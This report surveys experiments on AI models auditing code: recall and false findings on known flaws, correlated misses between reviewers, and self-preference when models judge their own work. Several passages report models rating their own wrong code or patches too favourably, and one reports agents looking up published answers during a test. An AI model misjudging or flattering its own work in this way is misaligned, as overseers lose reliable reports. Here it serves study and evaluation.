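The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the share of flaws that both reviewers miss is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28. The second reviewer therefore reduces the missed flaws from 40% to 28%, which is half the reduction an independent reviewer would achieve (40% to 16%). At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer finds no additional flaws.

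Two reviewers can miss many of the same flaws even if they have nothing in common. Suppose that half of the flaws are easy, so that each reviewer misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 75%. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall. Even if chance alone decides which flaws of each kind a reviewer misses, both will miss about 0.25% of the easy flaws and 56% of the hard ones, or about 28% of the total. Choosing an auditor from another company may remove blind spots that come from training, but it doesn't make the hard flaws easier to find.

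The classic experiment on this problem involved human programmers. Engineers had proposed making critical systems more reliable by running several independently written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran every version on a million more.

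Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently, at their individual rates, more than one program would have failed on about 126 tests. More than one actually failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed together. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Several were errors in reasoning rather than typing. For instance, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements.

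Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied a single application and that multiple versions could still be useful. Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers later published a reply. The experiment concerns people writing code, not models reading it, but it does show that people working independently can make the same mistakes.

Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. It may therefore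 be hard to pair two excellent models with different weaknesses.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. An auditor model that makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the code would approve the code for the same reason.

None of these percentages can serve as ρ in the formula. They describe how often two models agree once both are wrong, while ρ depends on how often both are wrong in the first place. The questions weren't about code, either. (A later section covers experiments that measure the overlap between code reviewers.)

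More recent evidence suggests that the method of combining reviewers' findings matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A company that kept only the findings most reviewers agreed on could likewise discard a real flaw that a single reviewer had noticed. Keeping every finding would avoid this, but someone would have to check many more false positives.

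### What a clean report is worth

A clean report should make the company more confident, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose that before the audit there is a 30% chance that the order service has a serious flaw, and that the auditor would report such a flaw 60% of the time. Assume for now that sound code always gets a clean report. Of 100 such services, 70 are sound and get clean reports. The other 30 have a serious flaw, and the auditor misses it in 12 of them. That makes 82 clean reports, 12 of them wrong, so the chance of a serious flaw after a clean report is 12/82, or about 15%.

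The audit has halved the risk. Whether 15% is low enough depends on what a break-in would cost. A second clean report from another auditor with the same recall would lower it further, by an amount that depends on the correlation between their misses:

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both miss | Chance of a serious flaw after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | about 6% |
| 0.5 | 28% | about 11% |
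| 1 | 40% | about 15% |

The assumption about sound code is generous, since auditors raise false alarms. A clean report is informative only to the extent that sound code gets one more often than flawed code does. If only half of the 70 sound services got a clean report, while 12 of the 30 flawed services still did, there would be 35 + 12 = 47 clean reports. The chance of a serious flaw after a clean report would then be about 26%, only slightly lower than the 30% before the audit.

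The starting figure of 30% is a judgment about the code and its author, and doesn't come from the audit. The 60% also has to apply to the kind of flaw that worries the company. An auditor may catch nearly every SQL injection but have no information about the company's refund rules. If its recall for violations of those rules is close to zero, a clean report barely changes the chance that the code contains one.

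## Experiments on code with known flaws

The 60% recall assumed in the example above is close to what Li and colleagues measured when they asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to find known flaws in C and C++ programs. The agents had to search whole projects, and the researchers counted false findings as well as misses.

### Recall on 265 known flaws

The test set contains 265 flaws of eight types, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. The C and C++ flaws are memory leaks, uses of memory the program has already released, and null pointers, which point to nothing. In Java, path traversal gives an attacker access to files outside the intended folder, command and code injection run the attacker's instructions, and cross-site scripting puts the attacker's script into a page other people open. The last type is failing to close a resource, such as an open file.

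Li and colleagues took the flaws from three published collections and checked each case by hand. To limit the work of building old versions, they drew the C and C++ flaws of each type from the three projects with the most cases, so a few large projects dominate that half. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its usual tools but no internet search. The prompt included the type of flaw to look for, which made the task easier than auditing the order service, where nobody knows in advance what is wrong. A flaw counted as found if the agent reported the right place in the code.

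| Type of flaw | Flaws | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (C, C++) | 50 | 34 | 40 | 3 |
| Use of released memory (C, C++) | 25 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Null pointer (C, C++) | 35 | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Path traversal (Java) | 49 | 37 | 44 | 16 |
| Command injection (Java) | 11 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Cross-site scripting (Java) | 28 | 14 | 18 | 1 |
| Code injection (Java) | 17 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
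| Unclosed resource (Java) | 50 | 39 | 45 | 5 |

On C and C++, the two agents had a pooled recall of 59.55% and a pooled precision of 32.19%. Pooling counts each of the 110 flaws once per agent, so the recall figure means 131 detections out of a possible 220, not the share of flaws that at least one agent found. Codex found 66 flaws and Claude Code 65, but Codex reported 163 findings in total and Claude Code 244. On Java, Codex had a recall of 63.87% and Claude Code 81.94%.

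The averages conceal large differences between types. Both agents found at least three quarters of the path traversals and unclosed resources, but well under half of the uses of released memory. To spot the latter, a reader has to work out the order in which distant pieces of code run, whereas an unclosed file is often visible within one function. (This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.)

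The conventional analysers did much worse. CodeQL found about 14% of the flaws in each half of the test. Semgrep found none of the C and C++ flaws and 7 of the 105 Java flaws that its rules covered. The Clang Static Analyzer found nothing, and SpotBugs, an analyser for Java, found 23 of 155 flaws. The comparison may somewhat understate how useful these tools are, because popular projects often run such tools already, and flaws caught early never enter a collection of published vulnerabilities.

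Hybrid systems came closer on the kinds of flaw they specialise in. In INFERROI, a model labels the statements that open and close resources, and an ordinary algorithm then follows the paths between them. It found 33 of the 50 unclosed resources. Newer models did not generally help these systems find more flaws. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS, it found 23 path traversals instead of 24, though it gave fewer warnings, 305 instead of 381.

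### What a list of functions changes

Much of the gap between CodeQL and the agents comes from knowledge of the project. When Li and colleagues gave the tools the list of memory functions described earlier, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. The gains were larger for CodeQL, which rose from 6% to 56%, and RepoAudit, which rose from 0% to 48%.

CodeQL still missed 22 of the 50 leaks. Its built-in queries mostly track memory that a function holds in its own variables, so they often miss memory that the program stores inside a larger object and fails to release after an error. The agents have no such fixed limit. The list therefore explains much of their lead over CodeQL, but not all of it.

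This test covered one type of flaw and measured only recall. Li and colleagues also ran each configuration just once. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, Claude Code's gain of eight leaks could be partly luck, but all four tools improved, which is harder to explain by chance.

The agents tended to miss flaws in larger files, but this may be because those files were more complex rather than because they were longer, so splitting a file in two would not necessarily make its flaws easier to find.

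### Why findings were false

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins. They sorted 5,896 false findings from these runs by cause. In 63% of them, the tool misjudged the role of a piece of code, for example by treating a harmless operation as a sink. In 15%, it did not follow the code far enough through other functions, and in 9% it overlooked a guard or other operation that made the code safe.

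These percentages reflect IRIS more than AI auditors in general. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,640 of the 3,734 misjudged roles. IRIS labelled Java's `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in a table, as a dangerous operation, and one such label produces a false finding wherever the function appears. The counting method also favours misjudged roles, because the researchers assigned each false finding only one cause and checked for a misjudged role first.

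Claude Code's 103 false findings were more varied. It misjudged a role in 43 of them, read too little of the surrounding code in 20, overlooked a guard or release in 19 and followed an impossible path in 15. In one case, it reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel after correctly finding that a function called `create_cache` can fail and return without releasing memory it has set aside. It had not read the calling function, which detects the failure and jumps to a clean-up routine that releases the memory.

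Another model-based tool made an error when analyzing Vim, which has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. No build of Vim contains both, but the model's finding depended on the first of two consecutive calls running the Haiku version and the second running the Windows version.

CodeQL's false findings show the opposite problem of applying a rule without considering a project's conventions. Of its 6,345 warnings on the multimedia program GPAC, 4,827 were about missing null-pointer checks after calls to functions that never return null as GPAC uses them.

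### False findings on current projects

On the 24 current projects, the two agents behaved very differently. Codex reported 44 flaws and Claude Code 131.

| | False findings in C and C++ | False findings in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2 of 22 (9.09%) | 7 of 22 (31.82%) |
| Claude Code | 40 of 54 (74.07%) | 63 of 77 (81.82%) |

Subtracting the false findings leaves 35 apparently real flaws from Codex and 28 from Claude Code, even though Codex reported fewer findings in total. Claude Code cost less per finding ($1.77 against $2.93) but more per apparently real flaw (about $8.30 against about $3.70). These figures exclude the time people would spend on the false findings.

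The samples are small. In C and C++, 2 of Codex's 22 findings were false, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 28% for its false discovery rate. A company that expects the observed rate of one false finding in eleven could therefore get one in four.

A more serious concern is that Codex graded the findings, including its own, and a grader tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself, as Kim and colleagues found. The benchmark provides a way to look for such a bias, because there the list of known flaws decided what was real:

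| | Precision on known flaws | Precision on current projects, graded by Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, C and C++ | 40% | 91% |
| Codex, Java | 52% | 68% |
| Claude Code, C and C++ | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Code, Java | 33% | 18% |

Codex's precision rose in both languages when Codex did the grading, while Claude Code's stayed level or fell. A biased grader would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if many of the Codex findings counted as false on the benchmark were real flaws missing from its list. The code also differed between the benchmark and the test that Codex graded.

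Li and colleagues had people check 621 of Codex's labels, and 94.36% were correct. They sampled up to five accepted and five rejected findings per tool and repository. Codex seldom reported more than a few flaws in one repository, so the sample should include at least 39 of its 44 findings. This result is reassuring about Codex grading its own findings, but the agreement rate covers all tools together. About 35 labels were wrong. If just three of those were cases where Codex wrongly accepted its own findings in C and C++, its false discovery rate in those languages would be 23% instead of 9%.

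The researchers also estimate that 98.16% of all 6,442 labels are correct. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Codex labelled 92% of the findings as false, so a grader that rejected every finding would have agreed with Codex 92% of the time.

Codex probably does raise fewer false alarms than Claude Code, since its precision on the benchmark was also higher, but how few it raises is uncertain. Li and colleagues suggest that Codex investigates each finding more thoroughly, because it made 32 tool calls per finding and Claude Code made only 21. But Claude Code made almost twice as many tool calls in total (2,702 against 1,415), so the difference per finding may only show that Claude Code reports suspicions that Codex would leave out.

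Nobody knows how many flaws either agent missed in these projects, and neither can have read all of the code. The Linux network drivers alone have 3.9 million lines, or about 39 million tokens (words or parts of words) at roughly ten tokens per line. Codex took in at most six million tokens on any project, even counting text it received more than once. Its three findings in those drivers are therefore very weak evidence about the rest of the driver code.

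### Whether the models had seen the flaws before

Another drawback of testing on published flaws is that the flaws and their fixes may be in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a fix can point to the flaw without the analysis that new code would require, so its measured recall will be too high.

Li and colleagues read the session records and found no sign that the agents relied on vulnerability reports or patches. That makes open copying unlikely, but a model can recognise familiar code without mentioning it. Of the 24 current projects, 21 were in versions newer than August 2025, the reported end of both models' training data. However, new versions of old projects still contain old code, so the models may have seen some of it in training.

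In Liu and Böhme's test of CREED, Sonnet 4.6 identified most of the flaws even with a general prompt, although all of them were newer than its training data. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model did not have to search for the flawed functions, so the result does not show how much of Claude Code's recall on whole projects would remain if the flaws were equally new.

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, also chose recent flaws, disclosed in September and October 2025. In trial runs, some agents went online and found the published reports, so the researchers told the agents not to browse. They argue that the models had not learned the flaws in training either, because no model found the one disclosed first. This is weak evidence about the other three flaws in their test. The disclosure dates are better evidence, although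 the researchers could not be certain when each model's training data ended.

### Running the same audit three times

Neef and colleagues tested how much an audit's result depends on the model, the prompt and chance. They chose four plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. Each plugin had one known flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Six models audited every plugin with five prompts, and each combination was run three times. This produced 360 reports with more than 1,600 findings.

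Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.4 found it in just under half of their runs. Semgrep found none of the four flaws with its standard rules but reported 19 other issues.

No model gave the same result every time. The table shows the three commercial models. The last column does not appear in the paper but follows from its figures.

| Model | Flaw found, average run | Same result in all three runs | Flaw found at least once in three runs |
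|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% | 75% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 47% | 85% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 95% | 50% |

Claude ran three times on each of 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. Its results varied in 5 combinations and were the same in 15, including 5 for a plugin whose flaw it never found. That leaves 10 combinations in which it could have found the flaw every time. Its total of 38 successful runs is possible only if it did so in all 10 (30 runs) and succeeded in 8 of the 15 runs of the combinations that varied. Claude therefore found the flaw at least once in 15 of the 20 combinations.

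Repeating the audit helped Claude most because its misses were partly random. Gemini was the most consistent model and gained almost nothing, since it usually missed the same flaws again. If a company runs an audit twice and gets the same clean report, the agreement doesn't confirm that the code is free of flaws.

The one flaw that kept Claude from exceeding 75% was in Responsive Lightbox, a plugin for displaying images. All six models missed this flaw in all 90 runs. The plugin escapes a visitor's text, replacing the characters that could start a script, but then runs a search-and-replace on the result that can make the text dangerous again. The models that looked at this code concluded from the escaping that an attack was impossible. They may also have missed the flaw because it matters only if an administrator turns on an optional setting.

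Prompts that named the right type of flaw generally worked better than open-ended ones, while longer and more elaborate instructions made little difference. Someone who doesn't know the type could run a separate audit for each common type, but would then have more findings to check. Open-ended prompts already produced many findings, including 48 in one report by Claude. Neef and colleagues checked only whether each report contained the known flaw, so their experiment did not measure precision. Four plugins are also too few to rank the models with confidence.

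The experiment also included models that anyone can download. MiniMax M2.5 found the flaw in 48% of runs, the same as Gemini. Two Qwen models found it in 35% and 37% of runs, and gave the same result all three times in only half of the combinations. Results may be worse for models that fit on a laptop. Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, tried three open models on a gaming laptop and concluded that they cannot yet replace Bandit, a conventional scanner for Python. But they used Bandit's output as the answer key, so a real flaw that Bandit had missed would count as a false positive for the model. The experiment therefore measures how closely the models match Bandit's output, not how well they find flaws.

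### Bugs that reading overlooks

Searching the same code by another method can also reveal what an auditor misses. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, testing eleven Python web applications with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than those in the experiments above. Most of the bugs they looked for were ordinary errors rather than security flaws.

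Symbolic execution runs a function on symbols instead of actual values. At every branch, the tool records the condition under which the program would take it. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies these conditions and makes the function crash or break its contract, a short specification of what the function accepts and returns. Take these lines from the data tool Superset:

```python
if value.isdigit():
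    return int(value)
```

A Python program can crash when converting text to a number, even after checking that the text consists of digits, because `isdigit` accepts the superscript `²` but `int` rejects it. Few people would think to test this character, but a solver can find it because it searches all the inputs that pass the check.

The tool, CrossHair, needs contracts and a model of the database before it can run on such applications, and an AI agent wrote both. CrossHair found 221 bugs that the researchers' system could reproduce with a test on the real application. For comparison, Opus 5.5 inspected the same files directly. Four agents read each file, looking for logic errors, edge cases, damaged data and poor error handling, and another agent screened their findings. This inspection led to 1,824 reproduced bugs.

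Direct inspection was far more productive, but it missed a third (73) of the 221 bugs that CrossHair found. These were mostly crashes on unusual inputs such as empty strings, missing fields and odd characters. In the chat program Zulip, for example, the interface doesn't limit the length of a new password, but the library that rates password strength accepts at most 100 characters, so a 108-character password causes a server error. To find this bug by reading the code, an auditor would have to know the library's limit and consider that a user might exceed it. Inspection was better at finding code that runs without crashing but gives a wrong result.

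In the experiment, two readings by the same model also tended to miss the same bugs. While writing the contracts, Opus 5.5 flagged functions that looked defective. These functions contained 152 of CrossHair's bugs, and the separate inspection missed 28 of those bugs (18%). The inspection missed 45 of the 69 bugs in functions that Opus 5.5 had not flagged (65%). Both readings missed the same 20% of CrossHair's bugs, about twice as many as if their misses were independent. The correlation in the previous section's formula is about 0.46, so a second reading by the same model helps, but much less than an independent reader would.

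Granberry and colleagues compared the methods by function, so inspection got credit for a CrossHair bug if it reported anything in the same function, even a different bug. It may therefore have missed more than a third of CrossHair's bugs. Also, not every bug that a test can reproduce is worth fixing. One of the researchers examined 50 bugs from each method without knowing which method had found them, and judged 70% of the inspection's bugs to be real. Many of the others were intended behaviour or could not occur in practice. The inspection ran only once on each application, and another run might have caught some of the bugs it missed.

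### Planted errors and real ones

Another small experiment also tested the newest models, this time on documentation. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), an independent researcher, describes a private collection of notes and scripts that AI agents edit every day. The documents keep going out of date as the files around them change. The researcher listed 47 real outdated statements, planted 20 more errors, and had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each audit the collection three times.

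| Model | Real errors found, average run | Planted errors found, average run |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

A test with planted errors alone would have made every model look much better than it was. Even the recall on real errors is probably flattering, because 22 of the 47 came from an earlier AI audit and so were errors of a kind that AI audits can find. (Opus may have done worse than Sonnet on them because it left the reading to helper agents running on Haiku.)

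How many errors the audits caught depended heavily on the type of error. The nine audits caught all 27 instances of a planted wrong time in a schedule and 25 of 27 instances of a name that no longer matched. Another file directly contradicted both types of error. The audits caught only 6 of 18 instances in which a document misdescribed what a script does. Finding these errors is the closest task to a code audit, because the auditor has to understand the script and compare its behaviour with a claim.

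In every run, at least 93% of the findings were correct. Someone who checked them all would have judged the audit highly reliable without learning that it had missed at least half of the real errors. Repeating the audit helped here too, but three runs of Sonnet together found only 64% of the real errors, and all nine runs missed the same 12 errors.

This is one person's repository, and it contains documents rather than software. In both this experiment and the one on symbolic execution, newer models still missed errors that another method, or a person with the right list, could find. Neither experiment repeats the test by Li and colleagues, so they do not show how much recall on security flaws has improved with newer models.

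### What auditors find and miss

The table groups the results by how often the auditors succeeded. "Often" means in at least three quarters of the cases, and "usually missed" means every auditor in the row found fewer than half. Where a row gives two percentages, the first is for Codex and the second is for Claude Code.

| | What there was to find | Share found | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found often | Path traversal in Java | 76%, 90% | Li and colleagues |
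| | Unclosed resources in Java | 78%, 90% | Li and colleagues |
| | Memory leaks, with a list of the project's memory functions | 90%, 96% | Li and colleagues |
| | Planted schedule and naming errors that another file contradicts | 96% | Hassanzadeh Aliabadi |
| Found unreliably | Memory leaks, without the list | 68%, 80% | Li and colleagues |
| | Null pointers in C and C++ | 63%, 46% | Li and colleagues |
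| | Cross-site scripting in Java | 50%, 64% | Li and colleagues |
| | Code injection in Java | 41%, 88% | Li and colleagues |
| | Known flaws in four WordPress plugins | 35% to 63%, depending on the model | Neef and colleagues |
| | Bugs found by symbolic execution, mostly crashes on unusual inputs | at most 67% | Granberry and colleagues |
| Usually missed | Use of released memory in C and C++ | 40%, 36% | Li and colleagues |
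| | Command injection in Java (11 cases) | 18%, 45% | Li and colleagues |
| | Symbolic execution's bugs that the same model had overlooked before | at most 35% | Granberry and colleagues |
| | Text that a plugin makes safe and then rewrites (one case) | 0 of 90 runs | Neef and colleagues |
| | Wrong descriptions of what a script does | 33% | Hassanzadeh Aliabadi |

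## Experiments in which one model reviews another model's code

The experiments in the previous section mostly measured how well AI auditors find flaws in code that people wrote. When an AI agent has written the order service, the company also has to choose which model reviews it. The author model could review the code in the conversation that produced it or in a new session without that conversation (fresh-context review), or another model could review it (cross-model review). A new session removes the reasoning that led the author model to its mistakes, and a different model may also lack some of the blind spots that the author model got from its training.

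### Early critics from the same family

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to review short Python programs that ChatGPT had written. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one. They could consult a critic model as they worked, and tried to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed the programs, typically spending about fifty minutes on each. Others then rated the reviews without knowing which came from a model.

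CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, the raters preferred the model's review to the human one in 63% of cases. But the models also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Longer reviews tended to report more bugs, both real and nonexistent. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's review caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

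CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training), so the experiment did not test review between unrelated models. It shows that a critic can find many of the mistakes in a closely related model's code, but not whether an unrelated critic would find more. The programs were also short, and the critics never had to search a repository.

Later tests found that models judging code both accept wrong code and reject correct code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote functions from short descriptions. Each model then judged its own functions, the other models' functions and some written by people, and the researchers ran tests to see which functions were correct. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28%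 of the correct ones. In Python it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and only 46% of the correct ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a function was correct. These models are now old, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also reports that models frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements.

### Whether models favour their own work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues reported that models preferred their own summaries of news articles to summaries by others. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. If the same were true of code, the model that wrote the code would be a poor choice to audit it. But summaries have no agreed right answer, and a model that prefers its own summary may have written the better one.

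Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics, factual questions and short Python programs checked by tests. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that wrote better code also judged code better, with a correlation of 0.90. When the largest models preferred their own answer to a coding or factual question and only one of the two answers was correct, their own was the correct one more than 80% of the time.

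The remaining cases, in which a large model's own program was wrong and the other was right, are more worrying for an audit because the model still chose its own roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Smaller models did this less often, although the trend was weaker for code than for mathematics or factual questions.

This could be favouritism, but it could also be plain incompetence. If a model got a task wrong, it probably finds the task hard, and it might misjudge anybody's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same task. The judge again compares it with the better answer. For each judge, they calculate

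self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

After this control was applied to four earlier experiments, only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant, and about nine tenths of the measured effect disappeared. In the rerun of the 2024 summary experiment, both models tested were less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's.

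A small effect remained for code. On average, the eleven models had about a 33% probability of choosing a wrong program over a correct one when the wrong program was their own, and about 28% when it was another model's. The difference was statistically significant for seven of the eleven models and largest for Qwen2.5-72B, at about 10 percentage points.

For the company, this means a model approves its own bad code mainly because it can't tell the code is bad. Switching to another auditor would help most if the new model could have written the code correctly itself. But the evidence is indirect, because choosing the better of two short programs is easier than finding a flaw in a large one.

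The two studies also had different results on whether reasoning reduces the bias. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, reasoning had inconsistent effects and seemed to increase the bias in some models.

A model might also resist corrections to its own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this on text rather than code. Four models wrote texts that broke a simple instruction, such as to use only capital letters, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these valid fixes, while other models that saw the same drafts in a new conversation rejected 20.4%. The difference could easily be due to chance,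 and with only 85 drafts the experiment could have missed a moderate bias. The other models also differed greatly in strictness, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Two further studies did find self-preference, but neither tested code. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers to general questions, choosing answers of nearly equal quality, and found that more capable models often favoured their own answers more. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models checking answers about medical images favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong.

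### Reviewing in the same conversation

The bias may depend on whether the review takes place in the conversation that produced the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems with tests, and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The models rated patches in the conversation that had produced them and, for comparison, in a new conversation where the patch appeared as part of the user's message.

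When the model rated patches in a new conversation, about 99% of the time it rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply, mainly because ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones.

In one comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rated patches written by GPT-5. GPT-5 gave its own wrong patches higher scores when it had just written them than when it rated them in a new conversation, where its scores were close to Claude's. A fresh context may therefore be enough to remove this bias. Claude's scores did not rise, even when the researchers inserted a patch into the conversation as if Claude had written it. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself.

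The ranking in a new conversation was almost perfect, which suggests that the good and bad patches were easy to tell apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the conversation changes a model's judgment than of how well models audit code.

| Study | What the models judged | Code tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Their own answer against another model's | Yes | Large models often chose their own answer even when it was wrong |
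| Roytburg and colleagues | The same, with another model's wrong answer as a control | Yes | Most of the effect disappeared, but a few percentage points remained for code |
| Khullar and colleagues | Their own patches, in the same or a new conversation | Yes | Wrong patches got higher ratings in the same conversation |
| Guey and Bougault | Valid corrections to their own text | No | No detectable effect |
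| Yang and colleagues | Answers of nearly equal quality | No | Self-preference was often stronger in more capable models |
| *Verification Mirage* | Answers about medical images | No | Self-preference was stronger when the model was wrong |

### Ten ways to review the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compares same-session, fresh-context and cross-model review. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each of these 30 artifacts, for a total of 150 known errors. They included false facts, contradictions and missing functionality.

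Opus reviewed the artifacts in four ways. Three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash) each reviewed them with and without the original request. Each of the ten conditions ran three times on every artifact, for 900 sessions. A program compared the findings with the list of planted errors.

The table ranks the conditions by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Song calculated F1 for each session and averaged the results, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

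| Reviewer | What it received | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact and request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Artifact | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
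| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact and request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact and request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Artifact and request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over fresh-context review of the artifact alone (32.3% against 28.6%) was not statistically significant. However, 30 artifacts are too few to rule out a real difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the author model, so using a different model as the reviewer doesn't always improve the review.

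Only one condition differed significantly from fresh-context review. Opus scored 21.7% when it had finished a review and the prompt asked it to check again for anything it had missed. A company that wants a second opinion should probably ask for it in a new conversation.

A new session alone made little difference. Opus scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the artifact, a gap that could be chance. Opus did better in the new session in the first run (37.2% to 25.7%) but worse in the second (25.0% to 28.6%). This is weaker support for reviewing in a new session than Khullar and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Opus had planted the errors in other sessions, so the original conversation contained no mistaken reasoning for it to defend.

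The ranking changed when only the ten code artifacts were counted. Fresh-context review by Opus led with an F1 of 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the 50 planted errors in the code, about 20 per run compared with 18 for Opus, but its precision was lower, at 35.6% against 46.9%. A company that mainly fears missing a flaw might still prefer GPT-5.4. Some of the outside models' false positives were claims that real features did not exist, which the next section discusses.

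Given only the artifact, as Opus was, GPT-5.4 scored only 29.8% on code. Seeing the original request may therefore have helped it, which would make sense if an auditor needs to know what the code is for. But Opus's average over all artifacts was lower with the request than without it. Song did not test the differences on code for significance, and ten short programs are too few to settle the question.

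On the tutorials, every cross-model condition beat every same-model condition. The overall scores therefore combine two opposite patterns. The code figures are more relevant to an audit, though they come from fewer artifacts.

### Two reviews of one kind or one of each

If the company can afford two reviews, the overlap between them matters as well as their individual quality. In the first run, one fresh-context review by Opus matched 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one review by GPT-5.4, also with the artifact alone, matched 64. They had 35 errors in common, so together they matched

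56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%.

If the two reviewers had missed errors independently, both would have matched about 24 of the same errors (56 × 64 / 150), and together they would have matched about 96. They therefore tended to miss the same errors, as expected from the earlier discussion of correlated misses. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31, compared with about 0.46 for two readings by the same model in the symbolic execution experiment, although the two experiments are too different to compare closely.

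Two fresh-context reviews by Opus matched 64 errors in total. The first matched 56 and the second added 8, while the GPT-5.4 review added 29. The mixed pair of Opus and GPT-5.4 had a statistically significant advantage of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 22).

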